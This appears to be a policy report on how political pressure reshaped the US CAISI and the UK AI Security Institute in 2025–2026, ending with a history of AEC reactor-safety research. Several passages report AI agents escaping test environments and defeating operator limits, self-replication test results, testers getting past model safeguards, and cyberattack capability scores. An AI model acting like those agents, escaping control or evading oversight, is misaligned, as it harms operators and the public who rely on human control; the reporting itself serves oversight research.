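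Burns is an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in an August letter that many people attributed Burns's removal to the administration's hostility to that company (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The explanation is plausible, because the administration had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

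Officials knew where Burns had worked when they appointed him, and a conflict of interest would normally be handled by having him stand aside from Anthropic's cases, although there is a reasonable argument against choosing a director from a company whose models the centre tests. No law protected him, because the centre has no founding statute. Four days was too short for him to have changed the research, or for his removal to have ended any project. His removal is more likely to harm recruitment, because many of the people best qualified to lead such a centre have worked for a leading AI company.

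Fall took over, and on 5 May NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the centre test models before and after release, including in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers could see capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. NIST also said that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the president's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

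The Commerce Department then deleted the page. Visitors got an error message, and later a link to the centre's general website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that neither the department nor the White House explained the deletion when Reuters asked. It adds that several federal officials had questioned whether the government should have unreleased models at all, because foreign spies might try to steal them. That risk is a reason to guard the models closely, or even to end the agreements, but a poor reason to delete an announcement that many people had already read and that contained no test results. The programme seems to have continued.

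Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall resigned after about three months. Khanna also wrote that Fall had resigned, but on the next page cited press reports that the White House had ousted him. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head as well and still held both jobs in November. Raman has less reason than most acting heads to please the people who will choose a permanent head, since he already holds a more senior post, but running a large agency leaves him less time to defend a small unit inside it.

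### The June executive order and the pause on reports

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, though they may decline. An earlier draft reportedly specified 90 days.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, described the testing provisions in a letter to two White House officials later that month (Budd (2026)). The treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The three officials also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides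 when the government may share an assessment with developers and researchers.

In Budd's account, the order did not give this work to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick had put the centre in charge of unclassified evaluations of the same kind of risk. Gizmodo, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, reported that some officials thought Trump had assigned a new group to do what the centre was already doing. It described the order as a win for the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

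The same article, published on 9 June, reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Cairncross had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. The sources linked the instruction to worry that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the instruction. The centre's staff were expected to go on testing and to share their results inside the government.

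Budd supported the NSA's part in the process and did not ask for the order to be withdrawn. He argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on Chinese models had let American businesses avoid unsafe ones. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". His office published the request on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supports the president's wider AI policy, which makes it harder to dismiss his complaint as partisan.

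The White House finished its new framework for voluntary testing in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). Outsiders therefore could not read the terms on which companies were submitting their models, and had less reason than before to expect a report on the results.

### What the centre went on publishing

The Associated Press overstated the case in November when it reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. A NIST list and the separate pages for individual models show the following reports on particular systems.

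| Published | System tested | Developer's country | With UK AISI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | United States | Yes |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China | No |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Yes |
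| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | Not stated |

Three of these came out after officials told the centre to stop, and they were substantial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages and came out nine days after the centre finished it. According to CAISI's summary (2026), the testers found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of comparable American models.

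The assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave still more detail about attacks. The testers gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far it got towards exploiting each one. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone gave it initial access.

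So the pause was partial or short, or officials made exceptions. The first report appeared three weeks after Budd praised the centre's work on Chinese models. His letter may have helped get the report published, although nobody in the administration has said so. Every model report since the order concerns a Chinese system, with American models included mainly for comparison.

The June order did not cause the absence of reports on American models, since the lists show none after December 2024. One later item describes the centre's cooperation with American developers, but it isn't a full assessment of a model. By NIST's count, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with companies by May 2026, including some of the most advanced models of the time. Only the two joint tests of 2024 seem to have produced full public reports. Even if NIST counted repeated tests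 of one model separately, the public had seen very little of this work before Cairncross intervened.

The AI Action Plan directed the centre to study whether Chinese models followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing anything on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations. He asked Lutnick to respond by 1 September, explaining the loss of the directors, the deleted page and the block on reports, and saying whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda at all. The last question matters because managers could have either dropped the tests or withheld the results.

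The centre continued to publish guidance. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might act outside their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody directed and that defeat the operator's limits or human oversight. The practices cover preparing for incidents, monitoring agents, shutting them down, and containing them properly before work resumes. They also include notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

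This guidance covers loss of control, which Lutnick's list of risks did not name. It appeared after the incidents of 2026 in which agents broke out of test environments, which had demonstrated the risk. The NSA (2026) promoted the document as joint work by its Super Intelligence Security Center and the other two bodies, so a security agency was helping to spread safety advice. On 24 November the centre also asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI system improves what its users can do, and measuring it is a basic part of judging whether a model makes weapons easier to build.

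### The second renaming

The change from CAISI to CAISSI means almost nothing. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and agencies began replacing "artificial intelligence" with his preferred term, "super intelligence". NASA cited the order as its reason for revising Friesen's 2024 explainer, now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* NIST edited its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed.

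The remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the one from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other visible change is that the centre will work with "NIST staff" on standards, where the earlier version named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The 2025 renaming mattered because a new remit came with it. The loss of "safety" from the name that year does not by itself prove that the mission changed, since the remit barely moved when the name changed again.

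### Applying the four steps

The baseline is the institute's work up to the end of 2024, including the weaknesses already described. The pressure came through new terms for the consortium in March 2025, a new remit that June, the removal of a director in April 2026, and control over publication from June 2026.

The centre's annual budget was still $10 million in November 2026, according to ABC News. Inflation has reduced its value since 2024, while the models have become harder to test. Although a flat budget is not evidence of a targeted cut, the centre now has a wider range of tasks, including the study of foreign systems and international competition, and no extra money for them.

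Staff numbers are the biggest gap, since the Associated Press reported departures without giving a total. Anyone tracking named researchers could start with Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher whom the Biden administration appointed as the institute's head of safety.

Testing appears to have grown. The institute signed its first agreements with companies in August 2024, only a few months before Trump took office. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and three more companies had announced agreements to give it their models. The only source for the number of evaluations is NIST's announcement. The agency had a strong incentive to make the centre look busy, but it was describing work with named companies that could have contradicted it. The total is therefore probably accurate, but it gives little indication of how thorough each evaluation was.

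Scope and public availability are where the losses lie:

| Area of work | What happened | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Dropped from the consortium's terms and absent from the remit | New terms and remit, 2025 |
| Labelling of AI-made content | Dropped from both | New terms and remit, 2025 |
| Cyber, biological and chemical testing | Continued and probably grew | Protected by the remit |
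| Loss of control | Absent from the list of risks, then the subject of public guidance | Incidents of 2026 |
| Results for American models | Mostly unpublished since 2024 | Unclear, but earlier than the June 2026 order |
| Propaganda in Chinese models | Results missing from recent reports | Unclear |
| Cyber benchmarks under the June order | Classified from the start | Executive order, 2026 |

The hardest step is working out what would have happened without the pressure. UK AISI is the obvious comparison, but it can't serve as a control because its ministers also gave it a security mission in 2025. Some secrecy would have come under any president. Models were more capable in 2026 than in 2024, and a government that learned how to turn one into a weapon would not publish the method. Companies are also more willing to share an unreleased model if they know its test results will stay private.

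The changes to fairness research are easier to attribute. They came within months of the new administration taking office and matched its stated views, and no new evidence had appeared that discrimination by AI systems was less of a problem. Without the change of president, the institute would very likely have kept those terms in its consortium agreement. This is displacement, but its extent is unknown because nobody has listed the projects that stopped. By contrast, the evidence suggests that weapons testing has increased, with less of it done in public.

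### Were the reasons for secrecy good ones?

The administration offered three justifications, for different acts. Lutnick justified changing the centre's remit as a way to promote innovation. That is a choice about what public money should buy, and voters had just elected a president who promised lighter regulation. But the centre has never had power to regulate anyone, and companies can decline its tests, so it is hard to see which burden he was removing. OpenAI, which might have been expected to resent the tests, asked the government to strengthen the centre in the week before the Wall Street Journal's article. A company may, however, prefer a friendly voluntary tester to a regulator.

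Fear of misuse is a better reason for withholding results. It justifies leaving out a working exploit or a step in making a toxin, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding an entire report, because testers can say that a model's safeguards failed without printing the request that defeated them.

The centre's publications since June do not fit this reason well. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, so anyone can download them, run them privately and strip out their safeguards. A report that such a model will help with cyberattacks is more useful to a criminal than the same report about an American model that its developer still controls. Yet the centre published its reports on the Chinese models. Officials might answer that results for American models would show foreign governments how far ahead the United States is, or would expose company secrets. Those concerns are serious, but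 they are not the one the Journal's sources gave. Keeping propaganda results secret is even harder to justify, since knowing that a chatbot repeats the Communist Party's account of history does not help anyone build a weapon.

The case for a single security process is that the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does, and that companies should not have to submit the same model to competing offices. Budd accepted this and still wanted publication. A single process does not rule that out, since the NSA could run the classified tests while the centre published an unclassified summary of each. The order instead lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. An intelligence agency has little experience of informing the public and some reason to keep a flaw secret, since it may, for example, want to use the flaw against an adversary before anyone repairs it.

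### Closeness to the White House

The latest pressure concerns who the centre answers to. Formally, it still reports through NIST to the commerce secretary. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that it also reports informally to the White House, and the plan to move three senior officials there supports their account. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

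Supporters of the arrangement say it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence. In June, officials close to the president designed a testing process that put the Treasury and the NSA in charge, and the centre could do little about it from inside NIST. If its staff had taken part in those discussions, they might have argued for a role. Direct access to the president's advisers could also let the centre warn them within hours when an evaluation finds something alarming.

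The argument about money is weaker. The White House can ask for a larger budget, but only Congress can grant it, and members from both parties were already complaining that the centre had gone quiet.

Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry, which Trump has largely left to regulate itself. ABC News quoted Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who hoped that nonpartisan experts would make policy in the public interest. No one has produced an example of an altered finding at the centre. The evidence that officials held reports back is much stronger. Holding back a report is also easier than rewriting its conclusion, because a scientist may resign over a rewrite and say why. A scientist whose report is still "under review" has little evidence of interference to show.

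Informal reporting makes either kind of interference harder to detect. Under a formal arrangement, a named official receives a draft and returns it with comments, and a congressional committee can later ask for both versions. An adviser who phones a team leader to say that a result is unhelpful leaves no such record. The joint tests with Britain offer some protection, because UK AISI holds its own data and would have to agree to any change in a shared report. When the centre evaluates an American model before release and UK AISI does not, only the company has another copy of the results, and it has its own reasons to keep them private.

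## The UK AI Security Institute: more money under a security mission

Britain gave its AI testing institute a security mission about four months before the United States did the same. UK AISI has since won more grant money and a promise of an extra £120 million, while the US centre's annual allocation has stayed at $10 million. Defenders of the British change argue that a security mission protects safety research, because ministers find it hard to cut anything they have called national security. But the minister who gave UK AISI this mission also told it which harms not to work on.

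### What the renaming added and removed

Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess the risks of advanced models, and would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. In the same announcement, DSIT said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

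Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which could only be true if it had been doing very little on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, more or less said so when he described its focus as security "from the start".

Ten days later Kyle explained himself in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were responsible for bias, through work on AI assurance and a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The competition had offered about £400,000 in all and had chosen its winners in May 2024, so he was citing a small existing scheme and not transferring any work. Kyle also kept loss of control within the institute's remit. He cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people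 who misuse them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected immediately. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He linked the change to Britain's refusal that week to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had mocked "hand-wringing about safety".

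The American research group AI Now raised a different concern. It argued that military and security use of advanced AI could itself endanger national security, because the models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to such use. On this view, a security institute ought to examine the state's own use of AI, which would mean telling its defence partners things they might not like.

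On the day of the renaming, another government unit signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its assistant, Claude, in public services. Meyer (2025) treated the two announcements as separate in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, but the government was now seeking to work with a company whose models its institute tests.

### The institute's record up to the end of 2024

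The institute's work before the pressure began covers about 20 months, from the launch of the taskforce in April 2023 to the end of 2024. This is slightly less than the two years required by the four-step procedure, but a much better record than the US centre's. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It had also opened an office in San Francisco and released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use.

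That month it also published its first technical results, from tests of five models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, skill at cyberattacks, ability to carry out tasks as agents, and safeguards. Simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five. None of the tests measured discrimination, although DSIT had listed it among the early priorities and the institute had staff working on AI's effects on society. *Our First Year*, a retrospective by Ilott, the director, and Leung, the chief technology officer, begins with catastrophic harm and cyberattack. Hogarth's description of the early focus therefore seems fair.

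The institute's first grants were broader in scope. In October 2024 it opened a £4 million programme, offering up to £200,000 per project, to study how society could cope with deepfakes, misinformation and AI failures in sectors such as health care.

When ministers renamed the institute, they did not cut the budget, restrict publication or dismiss the director. Any effect of the renaming should appear in the choice of topics, not in staffing or the number of papers.

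### Which research grew and which stopped

| Area | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Early tests of AI agents | Tests of self-replication, then a public warning to the prime minister |
| Alignment | No large grant programme | £15 million fund in July 2025, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Safeguards | Tests of five models | Regular tests, with weaknesses reported to developers |
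| Effects on society | £4 million grant programme | Studies of political persuasion and emotional reliance |
| Criminal misuse | No dedicated team | Joint team with the Home Office |
| Discrimination | Listed as a priority, absent from the first technical results | Excluded by ministers |

The clearest growth was in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In March 2025 the institute opened a £5 million fund for outside research on alignment, safeguards, control and society's resilience. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment alone. Kyle, who had taken "safety" out of the institute's name five months earlier, announced it. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when it made its first 60 awards. Some of this is private money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. Even so, the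 first round was nearly four times the size of the 2024 grant programme.

The institute also continued its work on loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests whether a model has the skills it would need to copy itself, such as renting computing power and getting past identity checks. A project like that takes months, so staff must have begun it before the renaming, and it is poor evidence of what the new mission encouraged. Later results are better evidence, such as those in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. There the institute said that the best models' success rate on simplified self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

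According to the same report, the testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, but doing so was getting harder. For one kind of biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later.

The institute's research on society is the most surprising work to have continued. In its experiments, nearly 77,000 British people discussed political issues with AI models, to test what makes a model persuasive. Training a model to persuade and prompting it to give more information both made it much more persuasive, but the more persuasive versions also made more false claims. The results appeared in *Science*, and the institute featured them on its home page. Political persuasion is close to freedom of speech, which Kyle had excluded. The institute's managers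 evidently did not read that exclusion broadly, and nobody seems to have stopped the research.

The institute's research agenda, which includes human influence and societal resilience, is broader than ministers' descriptions of its work. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the Lords, listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The research on persuasion would be the easiest to cut if a minister limited the institute to that list.

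Discrimination testing is the one clear case of displacement. Little existing work was lost, and the larger loss is the work the institute might have done later. No other British public body has comparable access to leading models before release, so a university that wants to know whether a new model marks down applicants with foreign names normally has to wait until its public release.

### How much money the institute has

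On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute, to pay for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period the money covers. Spread evenly over three years, it would raise the institute's annual funding from £66 million to £106 million, an increase of about 60%.

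Most of the new security money went to other projects. The Treasury listed the institute's £120 million beside £165 million for detecting and countering biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find flaws in essential computer systems, and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". The institute's share of the four is 29%. The items are for defending the country against attackers, and none of them concerns discrimination.

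Two American comparisons give different ratios because they count the US centre's funding differently. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, put the centre's $10 million allocation at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the British institute has "almost six times" the centre's funding. It counts about $15 million for the centre by adding half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund is paying over two years. IFP, a Washington think tank, also puts the centre's funding at $15 million.

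The two estimates roughly agree once the British budget is in dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* valued the £120 million at $161 million, and at that rate £66 million is about $89 million:

89 ÷ 10 = 8.9 and 89 ÷ 15 = 5.9

The second figure matches Transformer's. The first is closer to a ninth than an eighth, which a different exchange rate or slight rounding would explain. Neither comparison includes the new £120 million. Congress could narrow the funding gap, but the House bill to establish the centre in law would allow only $20 million, because of a ceiling set by the chamber's spending committee. A draft bill that nobody has introduced would authorise $100 million.

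The two countries' capabilities differ less than their budgets suggest, because the US centre can also draw on NIST's other staff and the national laboratories. Still, the British institute has more than three times as many people, and its work is easier to find. Transformer reports that, in documents published with their leading models in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and the US centre with none. The US centre may have passed on findings that the companies kept private.

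### Canada, France and the international network

Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, less per year than even the US centre's allocation. The government does part of the work, and part goes through CIFAR, a research charity that funds academics. The institute still had "safety" in its name when it joined Britain's Alignment Project in July 2025.

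France put its institute under security oversight from the start. At the end of January 2025, two weeks before Kyle's speech in Munich, it announced the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA). The government linked four existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing institute Inria, rather than creating a new legal body. It placed INESIA under the prime minister's defence and national security secretariat and the economy ministry. The French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, so the choice of a defence secretariat to steer INESIA is better evidence of what the government wanted than the name is.

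These countries, the United States, Britain and others formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. They again dropped "safety", but this time replaced it with a description of method rather than a security mission. A network with that name can include governments that disagree about which risks matter, as Britain and the United States did by then, but it may find it harder to explain what its measurements are for.

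### Did the security label protect the research?

The argument for the label is partly political. In early 2025, the American vice-president had just publicly dismissed safety, Kyle's government wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and the American institute was about to lose its name and its fairness work. An institute with "safety" in its name might have looked like an obstacle to growth. Calling its subject security let ministers defend spending on it to colleagues who cared little about AI but a lot about cyberattacks. The Treasury used that reasoning in October 2026, when it put the £120 million under the heading "AI Security" and argued that investors need protection from AI-enabled threats.

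The security label was also broad enough to cover alignment research, although it does not sound like defence and many of the people who do it are mathematicians and computer scientists with no connection to the security services. Kyle could fund it because he had already told Parliament that a model acting on its own might threaten the country.

However, the institute had done well before "security" was in its name. Rishi Sunak's government gave the original taskforce £100 million when its stated subject was safety. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects promised by its predecessor, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but kept the institute under its old name. So ministers were willing to fund safety research as such, even while they were looking for cuts.

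The American case also counts against the argument, because the US centre received a similar security mission in June 2025 and its allocation did not rise. A security label is therefore not enough to bring in more money. British ministers probably paid more in 2026 mainly because the models had become more capable and AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other people's systems. An institute with "Safety" still in its name would have had an excellent case for money that autumn. The security label may have made the Treasury's decision easier, and it may have mattered more in 2025, when there had been fewer frightening incidents, but no published budget paper shows how officials reasoned.

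Critics reply that the security label narrows which harms count. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that the government had taken important steps on some AI risks, "especially around national security", but that gaps in the law could leave people suffering other harms unprotected. The report gives the example of systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The institute always concentrated on the most advanced general models and would probably never have tested a prison's profiling tool, so the renaming didn't cause that failure. But Kyle had assured Onwurah that his department would deal with bias, and Burnham abolished the department 17 months later. The committee found no single body coordinating the regulation of AI.

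The charge that the label brought secrecy has less support. The institute withheld the names of the five models in its first technical results, nine months before it became a security institute. Since then it has continued to publish on sensitive subjects, sometimes naming the systems. In 2026 it reported that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. Readers learn much more about the danger of current models from UK AISI than from the US centre, which has a similar mission. The difference comes from who controls publication and what those people want.

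Parliament has had more trouble arranging to meet the institute. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked for a meeting while it was gathering evidence on AI and work. The institute took almost two months to confirm, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The committee's chair complained that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute was changing departments that summer, so disorganisation is at least as likely as secrecy to explain the delay. It did give public evidence on 13 October (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*).

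On this evidence, the security label probably helped protect research that ministers could connect to a national threat, which includes most of what the institute was already doing. It did not protect discrimination testing, and ministers used it to justify excluding that work. This exchange gives people who mainly fear loss of control a reason to be pleased, but not those who mainly fear unfair treatment by machines.

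### What a hostile minister could do

UK AISI has not yet had a minister who wanted it to do less. Kyle changed its remit but liked the institute, and Burnham has brought it closer to himself, so the last three years don't show how well its research would survive under a minister who thought the risks were exaggerated.

Such a minister would face few legal obstacles. Kyle excluded bias with only a speech and a letter, and a successor could exclude loss of control the same way. The institute's staff are civil servants, and officials choose the director. Between late 2024 and autumn 2026 the post passed from Oliver Ilott to a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, and then to Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI. These changes did not visibly alter the research, but they show how easily a government can put someone it trusts in charge. In July 2025 an MP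 asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, and the minister made no commitment in the reply, which Parallel Parliament published.

The institute's current place in the Cabinet Office adds a conflict of interest. According to the UK government's account of the July 2026 changes, the Cabinet Office also took responsibility for AI strategy and for the adoption of AI across the civil service, and a new AI Taskforce there is meant to "unlock the opportunities" of the technology. If the institute found a dangerous flaw in a model that the Cabinet Office was about to give to half a million officials, the same department would employ the testers and want the purchase to go ahead. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a role that included economic growth, according to the Cabinet Office's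 *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her closeness to Downing Street probably helped the institute to get a hearing, but that advantage depends on who is prime minister.

Some of the institute's work would continue even if a minister turned against it. Anyone is free to copy Inspect, universities hold the Alignment Project's grants, and companies and charities supply part of that fund. The staff could find better-paid jobs within weeks, but that would not save the institute. A minister could not easily transfer its access to unreleased models to another body, because companies give that access voluntarily to people they trust. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that both this cooperation and the institute's supply of talent need protection, and lists the lack of a legal right to test models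 among ten gaps in British policy.

This access has already proved fragile under pressure from Washington. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had asked the companies not to share models with the British before release. By 11 October it had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. The £66 million budget did not help during those weeks, and a security mission may have made matters worse, because a government that treats advanced models as a matter of national security has a reason to keep them from foreign testers, even friendly ones.

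The institute's most important publication so far also depended on a politician's consent. On 29 November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. In a passage that Burnham read to MPs the next day, they said they believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

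This was a plain warning about loss of control from an institute with a security mission, which is evidence against the fear that the mission would silence such work. But according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the directors published the letter at Burnham's request, on the day he called for an international agreement on AI safety. The letter supported his policy. A prime minister who had just promised voters faster growth from AI could have kept it private.

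## Separating safety research from promotion: nuclear laboratories and weapons testing

UK AISI shares a department with the officials who want the civil service to use more AI, and the US centre belongs to a department whose main job is to help American business. The same conflict was more direct at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which from 1954 both promoted nuclear power and decided whether nuclear power stations were safe. Congress broke up the AEC twenty years later, and historians have since had full access to its files, so we know in unusual detail how its safety researchers fared.

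### Reactor safety and the breeder

The AEC employed few scientists directly. In 1969 it had about 7,200 staff, while its contractors had about 125,000, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), written by a historian at the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work. The company Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and the University of California ran Livermore, which designed weapons.

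The biggest safety question of the late 1960s was what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, the fuel goes on producing heat, and the core may melt. Every large new plant had an emergency system to pump in more water, but nobody had tested one in a real accident. The AEC planned to do so in Idaho by deliberately causing the accident in a small reactor called LOFT (Loss of Fluid Test).

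The AEC's licensing staff wanted the results because companies were applying to build much larger plants. But Milton Shaw controlled the research, and he was also in charge of developing the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes. The commissioners and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the powerful congressional committee that oversaw them, wanted the breeder quickly. When the White House budget office refused to let safety spending grow as the AEC had asked, Shaw cut research on ordinary reactors. Walker puts spending on that research at about $23 million a year from 1968 to 1971, down from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s.

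Some of the money went to breeder safety research, which received $7 million in the 1970 financial year, so total safety spending may have fallen less than these figures suggest. But companies were about to start up dozens of ordinary reactors, while the prototype breeder was still being planned. The budget office also asked why the AEC needed more safety research on reactors it was already licensing as safe, a hard question for any agency that has spent years reassuring the public.

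Besides the breeder, Walker blames LOFT's delays on a major redesign in 1967, poor management by the contractor Phillips Petroleum, and Shaw's insistence on strict quality standards for the test reactor. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect the main tests to begin until late 1974.

At the end of 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four smaller tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a commercial core. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out of the broken pipe without reaching the core, which nobody had predicted. The tests did not prove that a real system would fail, because the model was crude and had only one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four. Oak Ridge scientists had meanwhile found that the metal tubes holding the fuel could turn brittle at lower temperatures than manufacturers claimed.

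The AEC withheld the Idaho results for months, even from the Joint Committee, which it told only after two members had heard about them on a visit to the site. Five plants were awaiting a decision and dozens more were in the queue. When Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, began to investigate, he learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT were about to lose their jobs and that there was no money to reassemble the test equipment. The *Washington Post* published the story in May 1971. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, asked the budget office for emergency research money and got $2 million, though one of his senior managers thought the AEC needed $30 million or $40 million.

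Shaw was entitled to make budget decisions that changed which questions researchers could study, however unwise those decisions look now. But by keeping the test results quiet, the agency interfered with an answer in which it had a stake.

### Why Weinberg left Oak Ridge

The physicist Alvin Weinberg had directed Oak Ridge since 1955. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2008), his growing concern about reactor safety put him at odds with the AEC. In 1972 managers at Union Carbide told him he was fired. He took a year's leave and formally resigned in December 1973.

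Safety was probably only part of the quarrel. Oak Ridge had been developing its own molten-salt breeder, and Shaw had chosen a different design. In an interview quoted in Barton's *Milton Shaw*, Weinberg said he admired Shaw in many ways, and that the commission had decided his own views were "out of touch" with where the industry was going. But he recalled in his memoirs that Chet Holifield, a leader of the Joint Committee, had told him it might be time to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety.

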